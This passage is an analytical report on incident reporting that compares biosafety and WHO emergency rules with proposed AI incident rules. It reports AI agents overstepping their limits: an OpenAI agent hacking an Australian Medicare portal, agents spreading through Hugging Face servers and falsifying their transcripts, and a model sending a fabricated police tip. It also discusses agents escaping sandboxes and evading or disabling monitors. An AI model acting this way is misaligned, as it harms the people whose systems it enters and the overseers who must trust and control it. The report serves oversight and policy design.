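Congress tightened the rules soon after the attacks. The United States had regulated transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, but laboratories could possess them without registering. Since 2003 laboratories have had to register, list everyone with access and submit to inspections. The FBI checks each person's records, and approval lasts three years. Later rules added stricter checks for the most dangerous select agents, including assessing each person's suitability before they get access and monitoring them afterwards.

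At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval for access, according to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. That year the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, including seven who were in the country unlawfully and six who had serious criminal convictions. Ivins had no convictions and would probably have passed such a check. Colleagues and supervisors are more likely to notice that someone is becoming dangerous, but they need to know whom to tell.

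Counting the material gives limited protection against theft. Bacteria multiply, so a thief needs only a drop from a flask, too little for anyone to notice. When the Army laboratory checked its stocks in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its records. Checking stocks against those records would not have revealed a theft from any of these vials. Model weights are just as easy to copy without removing the original, so for both it makes more sense to monitor who has access than to count what is left.

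### Reporting a release, loss or theft

Under American rules, a theft is an unauthorised taking of a select agent and a loss is a failure to account for one. A release occurs when a worker is exposed to an agent or the agent escapes the primary barrier, such as a safety cabinet. A needle stick or a bite from an infected animal can therefore count as a release even if nothing leaves the building.

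A laboratory must report a theft, loss, or release immediately. For a theft or loss, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires the laboratory to give the name of the agent, an estimate of the quantity and time, the room, and the police agencies involved. The laboratory must report even if it has already recovered the material, which removes a common excuse for delay, as the nuclear rule against a "grace period" does. It must also submit a written form within a week.

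The programme reports every theft or loss to the FBI and reviews every release to decide whether workers were at risk. It can suspend a laboratory's registration or refer the laboratory for fines, though it suspended no registrations in 2024. Inspectors made 196 visits to the 230 registered organisations that year, and some visits were unannounced.

The figures for 2024, released in September 2025, were still the newest on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026:

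| Reports in 2024 | Number | What the reviews found |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 | None to review |
| Losses | 9 | Eight record-keeping problems, and one item that the laboratory recovered |
| Releases | 273 | 231 exposed workers, but nobody fell ill |

Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test patients' samples, sent 190 of the 273 release reports. They accounted for 876 (93%) of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. Their staff often open a sample on an ordinary bench before they know what it contains. If AI follows the same pattern, many exposures will come from models that nobody has yet classed as dangerous.

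The absence of illness is encouraging, and the Federal Select Agent Program adds that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. The count of zero thefts is weaker evidence, because a theft like the one investigators describe in the anthrax case would appear in the figures only if someone noticed it.

### Accidents that nobody reports

Worldwide figures are much less complete. Williams and colleagues write that the known record "dramatically undercounts the true event rate" of laboratory infections. Mild cases go unnoticed, and those responsible for a large outbreak have strong reasons to hide it. The published cases are therefore mostly of moderate severity and from relatively open countries.

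One list of accidental or deliberate exposures worldwide contains 71 between 1975 and 2016, fewer than two a year. American laboratories reported 231 releases with worker exposure in 2024. The definitions differ, but such a large gap suggests that most accidents worldwide are not publicly recorded.

Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 laboratory leaks since 1901, of which 80% caused cases in the wider community and 41% caused deaths. These percentages are a poor measure of how dangerous a typical leak is, because researchers rarely publish reports of leaks that infect nobody. Published cases of escaped AI agents have the same bias.

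Governments have also hidden accidents. After the Sverdlovsk release, senior officers learned what had happened but city officials did not. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth 13 years later.

Williams and colleagues want governments to make reporting compulsory, publish the results and protect staff from losing their jobs or funding over a report. They admit there is little evidence on which safety measures work best, partly because investigators see so few failures. According to a 2021 index they cite, only six of the 26 countries with a level 4 laboratory had rules for overseeing especially dangerous research.

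Monitoring outside a laboratory can detect accidents that staff don't report or don't know about. In the Netherlands in 2022, sewage tests found poliovirus, and officials traced it to a laboratory worker who had no symptoms. Such monitoring also gives staff less reason to hide an accident, because others will probably discover it anyway. The member states of a joint AI laboratory could get the same benefits by monitoring its outgoing network traffic with sensors that the laboratory's managers can't switch off.

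A laboratory could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing staff reports with an independent review of its logs. Suppose staff report 40 incidents in a year, and the reviewers find 30, of which staff had reported 12, or 40%. If staff reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, and about 42 of them appear on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that are hard for staff to notice also tend to be hard to find in logs.

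### Physical walls and software walls

Containment is easier to test for a virus than for an AI agent, because a virus does not look for a way out. Engineers can measure how many particles pass through a filter and expect the same result the next day. An AI agent may search its whole sandbox for weaknesses and share what it finds with other agents, so one agent's failure to escape is weaker evidence that the next will fail. Low air pressure inside a biology laboratory also makes a small crack fairly harmless, because air flows inwards. Most network connections carry data both ways, so a small flaw can be enough for a complete escape.

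A virus is also easier to contain than an AI agent because it needs time and a host to spread. The incubation period of SARS is usually no more than ten days, so officials can quarantine a contact for that long and then be fairly sure the person is safe. In contrast, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours. A hidden copy of an agent could also stay inactive for months, so no quarantine period would rule it out.

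Biologists have to let people in and out of a laboratory, and every worker is a possible carrier, whereas engineers can run an AI agent on machines that nobody needs to touch. Engineers can also stop an agent in the middle of a task, keep an exact copy and examine every recorded step. Investigators in Singapore had to reconstruct an accident nobody had noticed from contaminated samples and genetic sequences. Biologists would not release a live virus to test containment, but engineers can set agents to attack a sandbox thousands of times before using it, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

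A joint laboratory could combine the two by testing its most dangerous models in a building with no outside network connection, where guards search people for storage devices and a switch cuts the power. This would stop an agent from copying itself over the internet, but someone would still have to carry the test results out. If those results include code that the model wrote, staff should examine it before running it elsewhere, just as the workers in Beijing should have checked that their virus was dead.

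## How the World Health Organization declares and handles a health emergency

The International Health Regulations are the rules under which countries tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. They bind 197 states, compared with 136 parties to the nuclear notification convention, and unlike that convention they set deadlines in hours. Until governments rewrote them in 2005, two years after SARS, the regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They now cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause, including a laboratory escape.

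When the WHO's annual assembly adopts regulations, they bind every member state that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. As a result, the 2005 International Health Regulations took effect in nearly every country within about two years. Rules on AI accidents could take effect as quickly, but only through an organisation whose members had already agreed to be bound this way.

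### Four questions

Every state must have a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Clinics and hospitals report unusual illness or deaths to local health authorities, who pass urgent reports up to the national level. National officials have 48 hours to assess them, using a flow chart at the back of the Regulations. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) gives the current wording, which sorts events into three groups:

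| What officials have found | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Smallpox, polio from a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS | Notify the WHO, even of one case |
| Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and similar fevers, West Nile fever, or another disease of regional concern | Answer the four questions |
| Any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause | Answer the four questions |

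The questions are:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, which gives it up to 72 hours from the time an urgent report reaches national officials. This period starts much later than the one for American nuclear plants, which begins when their instruments show a problem. Unexplained deaths in a village could continue for a month without breaking any deadline if nobody reports them to the capital.

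Officials can also answer the four questions wrongly. Suppose they answer "no" by mistake 30% of the time when the right answer is "yes", and never make the opposite mistake. They would notify the WHO of 92% of events that meet all four criteria, but only 49% of those that meet exactly two. The short list of always-notifiable diseases avoids this problem because it leaves almost nothing to judge. That makes it an attractive model for AI triggers too. However, the list covers only cases that match the WHO's definition of the disease, and the student who caught SARS in a Singapore laboratory in 2003 did not match it at first. Officials can still use the four questions to assess cases like his.

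An Ebola outbreak in 2026 shows how the questions apply. By 16 May, authorities in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that causes most Ebola epidemics.

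- **Serious?** Yes. Dozens of people had probably died, including at least four health workers, and this virus had no approved vaccine or treatment.
- **Unusual?** Yes. There were strange clusters of deaths outside hospitals, and the virus had caused only two known outbreaks before.
- **Likely to spread abroad?** Yes. Two travellers from Congo had already tested positive in Kampala, the capital of Uganda, and one of them had died.
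- **Likely to bring restrictions?** Probably, since many countries had restricted travel from West Africa during its Ebola epidemic in 2014.

By then the answers were obvious. They would have been less clear some weeks earlier, when local doctors might have known only that several people had died of a fever. But the first two questions can be answered without a diagnosis, and two yes answers are enough.

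### When a government does not report

The WHO can use news reports, doctors' online networks or a tip from another government without waiting for the country concerned to notify it. It must ask that country to verify the information before acting on it. The country then has 24 hours to reply and share whatever it knows.

Other states should also tell the WHO within 24 hours, "as far as practicable", if they find cases that came from abroad. This gives the WHO a second source, much as Sweden's radiation alarm gave the world one in 1986. When the United States accepted the Regulations, it declared that it would not consider reporting practicable if the report undermined its armed forces' operations. Some members of a joint AI laboratory would probably ask for a similar exception. The others should refuse it for incidents inside the laboratory, since a member could otherwise call almost any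 hacking research a military matter.

The WHO can't send investigators into a country without its consent. It can offer help, and if the country refuses and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. Otherwise it usually keeps a notification confidential until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally, or found evidence that the country can't contain it. Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to report early, but neighbouring countries may lose days of preparation.

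### Who declares an emergency

The main alert in the Regulations is a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event qualifies.

The Director-General first consults the affected country on whether there is an emergency. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts whom the Director-General selects for that event. The members should include at least one expert whom the affected country has nominated. The country may present its case but can't ask for a postponement to do so. If the country agrees that there is an emergency, the text only requires the Director-General to ask the committee what to recommend.

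The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, and the committee only advises. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the 15 committee members opposed it. dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reports that he declared the Bundibugyo emergency in May 2026 before convening the committee. Acting before the committee meets is sensible when the facts are clear, and it resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an AI project, in which staff halt the work first and the board meets afterwards.

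A declaration gives the WHO very little new power. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed, and countries are free to ignore them. If a country restricts travel or trade much more severely than the WHO advises, it must explain its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO may ask it to reconsider but can't punish it.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

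Investigators later identified the probable first case of Guinea's Ebola outbreak as a small boy who fell ill in a village in December 2013. Few doctors in the region had reason to suspect Ebola, and the virus spread for almost three months before Guinea's health ministry raised an alarm in mid-March 2014. A French laboratory identified the virus about a week later, and the WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

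Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after that announcement. By then four countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 930 deaths. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300.

WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that some officials feared the affected countries would see it as a hostile act. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded that year that the delay was unjustifiable. It found that the WHO had hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy, was reluctant to challenge governments, and lacked the staff and money for a large emergency. The panel also wanted an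 intermediate level of alert so that the WHO could raise concern before declaring a full emergency.

### COVID-19, December 2019 to January 2020

The COVID-19 alarm moved much faster, although it was still too slow for the virus:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early December | The first known patients fall ill in Wuhan, China |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, which leak online |
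| 31 December | WHO staff find a public statement from the commission and other reports |
| 1 January | The WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China sends information on 44 cases |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes from person to person |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and cannot agree, and Tedros does not declare an emergency |
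| 30 January | The committee meets again, and Tedros declares an emergency |

The WHO's right to use unofficial reports worked well, since its staff learned of the outbreak within about a day of the Wuhan notices. The information from China took about two days to arrive, despite the 24-hour rule. The Regulations were partly responsible for the delay in the declaration. Several committee members thought on 23 January that it was too early to declare a full emergency and complained that they had no lesser option, a gap Stocking's panel had pointed out in 2015. In the eight days between the first meeting and the declaration, confirmed cases in China rose from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700, though wider testing explains part of the increase.

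In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. The panel was at least as critical of the many governments that then waited to see how the virus would develop and did little in February. It recommended giving the WHO the power to publish information about an outbreak without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

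An earlier declaration would have gained about a week, but many governments lost a month after the declaration. The Bundibugyo epidemic is further evidence that an early alarm is not enough. Tedros declared that emergency when Congo had reported about 250 confirmed and suspected cases, far fewer than the 1,700 of August 2014. Six months later the epidemic had reached more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces, according to WHO (2026). WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that when the committee met in August, Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Uganda's outbreak began with imported cases and eastern Congo has armed conflict. But both countries received the same alert, so the difference must lie mostly in their circumstances and their capacity to respond. The recommendations that WHO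 (2026) updated in late November called for better security and faster research.

### The price of reporting

When a country reports an outbreak, other countries often restrict travel and trade with it, which penalizes honest reporting. In 1994 India reported plague in the city of Surat. About 50 people died, but other countries stopped flights and imports, and India lost almost $2 billion by common estimates. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Stocking's panel found, nearly a quarter of WHO member states imposed travel bans or other restrictions that the WHO had not recommended. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Britain and many other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, and South Africa's government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science.

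A WHO committee that reviewed the Regulations after COVID-19 found that fear of restrictions discourages countries from reporting promptly. The fourth question in the flow chart is meant to turn this fear into a reason to report, but a government that fears restrictions can answer "no".

A rough example shows how strong the temptation to keep quiet is. Suppose an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an epidemic if the government keeps quiet and a 2% chance if it reports at once. An epidemic would cost the country $5 billion and the rest of the world $50 billion, but a report is certain to bring restrictions that cost the country $1 billion. On average, reporting then saves the country $400 million (8% of $5 billion), which is less than the restrictions cost it, and saves other countries $4 billion. Those countries could compensate it for the full $1 billion and still be $3 billion better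 off.

Compensation has to arrive early to have this effect. In 2017 the World Bank set up an insurance scheme to help pay for the response to large outbreaks. For Ebola, it would pay only after at least 250 deaths, including 20 in a second country. It paid nothing for the Congolese epidemic of 2018 to 2020, which killed about 2,300 people, because almost all died in one country.

Restrictions are sometimes justified, so a simple ban on them would not be the answer either. New Zealand closed its borders early in the COVID-19 pandemic and probably saved many lives. Ebola is easier to screen for, because people generally don't pass it on before they have symptoms. In May 2026 the WHO advised against closing borders, partly because people might then use informal crossings that are harder to monitor, Business Today reports. Even when restrictions are justified, it is unfair to make the country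 that gave the warning bear all the losses.

In a joint AI laboratory, the equivalent of a travel ban would be a suspended project or a lost share of computing time. Members could agree in advance that a site that promptly reports its own incident will get its computing time back once it fixes the problem, and that a site that conceals an incident will lose its time for longer. Members would still have to suspend dangerous work immediately, but they should lift the suspension once the danger has passed.

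### What the 2024 amendments changed

Governments proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations after COVID-19 and adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024. The adopted changes took effect on 19 September 2025.

The best-known change is a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one if a communicable disease already qualifies as an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

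- It has spread widely within several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires fast, fair and coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the WHO does not have to wait until hospitals are full. In May 2026 it decided that the Bundibugyo outbreak did not qualify.

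The new level mostly serves as a stronger warning, because nearly all the duties attached to it also apply to an ordinary international emergency. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the existing level. This seems a mistake, since the lack of a lower level contributed to the delay in 2020 and a higher level would not have helped.

Some smaller changes may be more useful. If a country refuses help during a serious outbreak, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", share its information with other states. The older flow chart, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, already covered events with unknown causes. The new one specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is what Wuhan's doctors saw in December 2019. Each state must also have a national authority to coordinate its work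 under the Regulations, because some focal points had too little standing to get information from other ministries. A new committee of all the member states will discuss how well the rules work, but it cannot punish anyone.

Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States, Germany and Brazil. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. Until they do, some countries will follow different versions of the same emergency rules.

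### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, countries cannot sign it until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

The annex is meant to settle a long-running dispute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, countries would share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated.

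Negotiators have not agreed on how to enforce this bargain. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody could then make a company share what it produced, and many want enforceable contracts. A round of talks in September also did not settle which pathogens the annex would cover or what a country must do when it detects one, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network.

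The members had hoped to finish by May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time. After another round in November, they aimed to have the annex ready for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The founders of an AI laboratory could face the same difficulty if they signed everything else before settling who benefits from shared information.

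### Seven days, one day, seven days

The Regulations set deadlines for governments but don't measure how quickly a country finds an outbreak or responds to it. Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation led by Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021 to measure this. A country has seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify the responsible health authorities, and another seven to complete the first steps of a response. These steps include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public.

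Counting from the first known patients, detection took almost three months for Ebola in Guinea and about three weeks for COVID-19, so both missed the first target.

Aaron Bochner and colleagues checked 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022:

| Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within seven days | 22 (54%) |
| Notification within one day | 29 (71%) |
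| Early response within seven days | 20 (49%) |
| All three | 11 (27%) |

If success at each stage were independent of the others, about 19% of events would have met all three targets. The observed share was higher, which suggests that some health services do well at every stage and others struggle throughout. The true success rate is probably lower than the observed share, because the study can't include outbreaks that nobody detected.

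Much of the value of 7-1-7 comes from the review afterwards. Staff write down the dates, work out which stage took too long and why, and fix the cause before the next outbreak. An AI laboratory could do the same after every incident and near miss, but it would have to count in hours. OpenAI's agents took less than seven hours to get from their first command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator access.

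## Which AI incidents must be reported, how fast and to whom

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The reporting rules that California, New York and the European Union have written for AI probably would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

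### The Medicare portal

The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file.

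The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The delay caused more anger than the impact, which Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called relatively minor.

| Australian eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, between 04:00 and 05:00 | The agent breaks into the portal |
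| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in, which it found while reviewing billions of old test and training runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in |
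| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

The break-in took up to 54 days to detect, and OpenAI took at least another 29 to notify the government. The government then needed nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office, even though the agency has a security centre that works around the clock. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the government had still taken nine days, the prime minister would have heard nine weeks after the break-in.

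Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before they contacted anyone, and had seen the break-in as a technical matter to raise with technical staff, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Both reasons are understandable, but a rule on early notice should overcome them.

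OpenAI now says it will notify victims before it fully understands an event. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales state government about another intrusion within 48 hours. This case was easier than the earlier one because OpenAI had begun to monitor its training runs in real time and had an alarm to act on.

Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia did not notice its own break-in. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion without the email, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems missed it. If the victim can't detect an attack, only the developer's records can reveal it. Searching those records afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000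 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 chips.

### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, five times the number used to train GPT-4. In late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed that threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

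New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority |
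| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
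| EU, Code of Practice | The same events, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Medicare break-in did not cause harm on that scale. The only Californian reporting category that doesn't depend on harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI has not reported that the Medicare agent deceived it. The Hugging Face case comes closer to this category because agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

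The European Code might count the Medicare break-in as a cyberattack, but a developer could reasonably argue that it was not a serious one.

If the duties had applied and OpenAI had discovered the break-in on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the Code's deadline for cybersecurity and 27 August under California's. All three dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But none of the deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. California's enacted law counts its 15 days from the day the developer discovers the incident, although an analysis by the California State Assembly described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. A developer that rarely searches its logs therefore has longer after an incident to report it than one that searches them every day.

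None of these reports would have gone to Australia either. California's law does not require a developer to tell the victim. The text of the law on Counsel Stack lets the Office of Emergency Services pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and national security, but it does not list foreign governments.

The Californian report is short, giving only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. A duty officer could write one in ten minutes. The law exempts reports from public records requests, which makes it easier for developers to be honest. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymous summary each year, so another laboratory with the same flaw might wait many months to read about it.

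Neither American law treats a capability jump as an incident, because a jump harms nobody. But California asks the largest developers to summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. At the recent pace, a model's abilities could grow by about two-thirds in that time.

The penalties are also uneven. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about two days of OpenAI's spending on its search through old records. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

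### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US technical standards agency NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The document's title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

The practices fit the Medicare case much better than the laws do, because they cover any control incident, even if nobody is hurt. They also cover near misses. A control incident is one in which an agent significantly oversteps its limits without being instructed to. Some don't involve hacking, such as an unauthorised payment or a message to an outsider. In July, for example, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to notice.

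"Without instructions" has a narrow meaning here. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the action counts as instructed under the practices. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but staff will often not know in the first hour whether the agent followed a hidden command or acted on its own. A joint laboratory should respond to both in the same way and classify the incident later.

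The practices follow the stages of an emergency:

- **Preparation.** Operators give agents the least access they need and assume that agents will find badly configured systems. Work starts or resumes only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detection.** They monitor the model, the software around it, the machines and the network. They also attack their own monitors, since an agent's output may contain something designed to disable the monitor that reads it.
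- **Response.** They shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve weights, checkpoints and logs. People check the main facts, and so do models from a different family, which are less likely to share the suspect model's faults.
- **Recovery.** They rebuild from copies known to be sound and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
- **Reporting.** They inform everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. They then make any reports the law requires and voluntarily send details to NIST and the NSA.

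If an incident happens during training, the repair must not reward the behaviour that led to it or teach the model to hide that behaviour better, a recovery step that applies only to AI. A laboratory that trained a model until its monitors stopped raising alerts could produce a model that had only learned what the monitors detect.

The last of the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October is for operators to tell the public about an incident as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Slides from a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority.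 The October practices encourage information sharing but can't compel incident reporting.

They may still gain some force, because lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and insurers to treat them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the new version may have one part on attacks that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended harm.

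TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices for addressing the laboratories but not the organisations their agents attack. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and over 80 cases in all. Mitiga sells protection to such organisations, so he has a commercial interest, but what happened at Services Australia supports his point. The agency had no instructions for handling an AI company's report about its own agent, and the email sat in a general inbox for a day and a half.

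Choosing who receives incident reports would be awkward for a joint laboratory, because some members might object to sending details of a dangerous model to the NSA, an American intelligence agency.

### Testing the triggers on ten incidents

A reporting rule works only if it picks out the right events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and then tried it on ten cases. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

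1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help to cause the event?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
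5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. **Spread.** Does containment require countries to work together?
7. **Permanence.** Does lasting damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others may share?

The three possible results are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response is needed). An event that meets an immediate trigger goes straight to "escalate", before anyone has confirmed harm. Severe harm that crosses borders also leads to "escalate", and a near miss leads to "alert".

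| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which used Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate |
| Sexualised fake images that many users made with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to users of chatbots | Escalate |
| A Russian military intelligence campaign with AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| More than 280 websites that planted Russian disinformation where AI developers collect training data | Escalate |
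| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| AI systems that reportedly chose targets for the Israeli military | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

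Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. Gomez and colleagues also varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change. They concluded that the criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part.

The test is informative but weaker than the term "stress test" suggests. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged them, and there were no independent answers to compare their judgements with. The severity ratings are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper, the Grok images and the psychological harm were escalated because each was severe enough when taken as a group, but neither reached the fourth level in any single category of harm. The paper counts this as a gap in the severity scale.

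The first criterion seems to come too early. It excludes an event if nobody can show that AI helped to cause it, which is how the ricin plot was discarded. In the first days of an emergency, the cause is often unknown. Neither the health regulations nor the American nuclear rules require a known cause before an event is reported. An AI laboratory would do better to send the first warning before asking about the cause.

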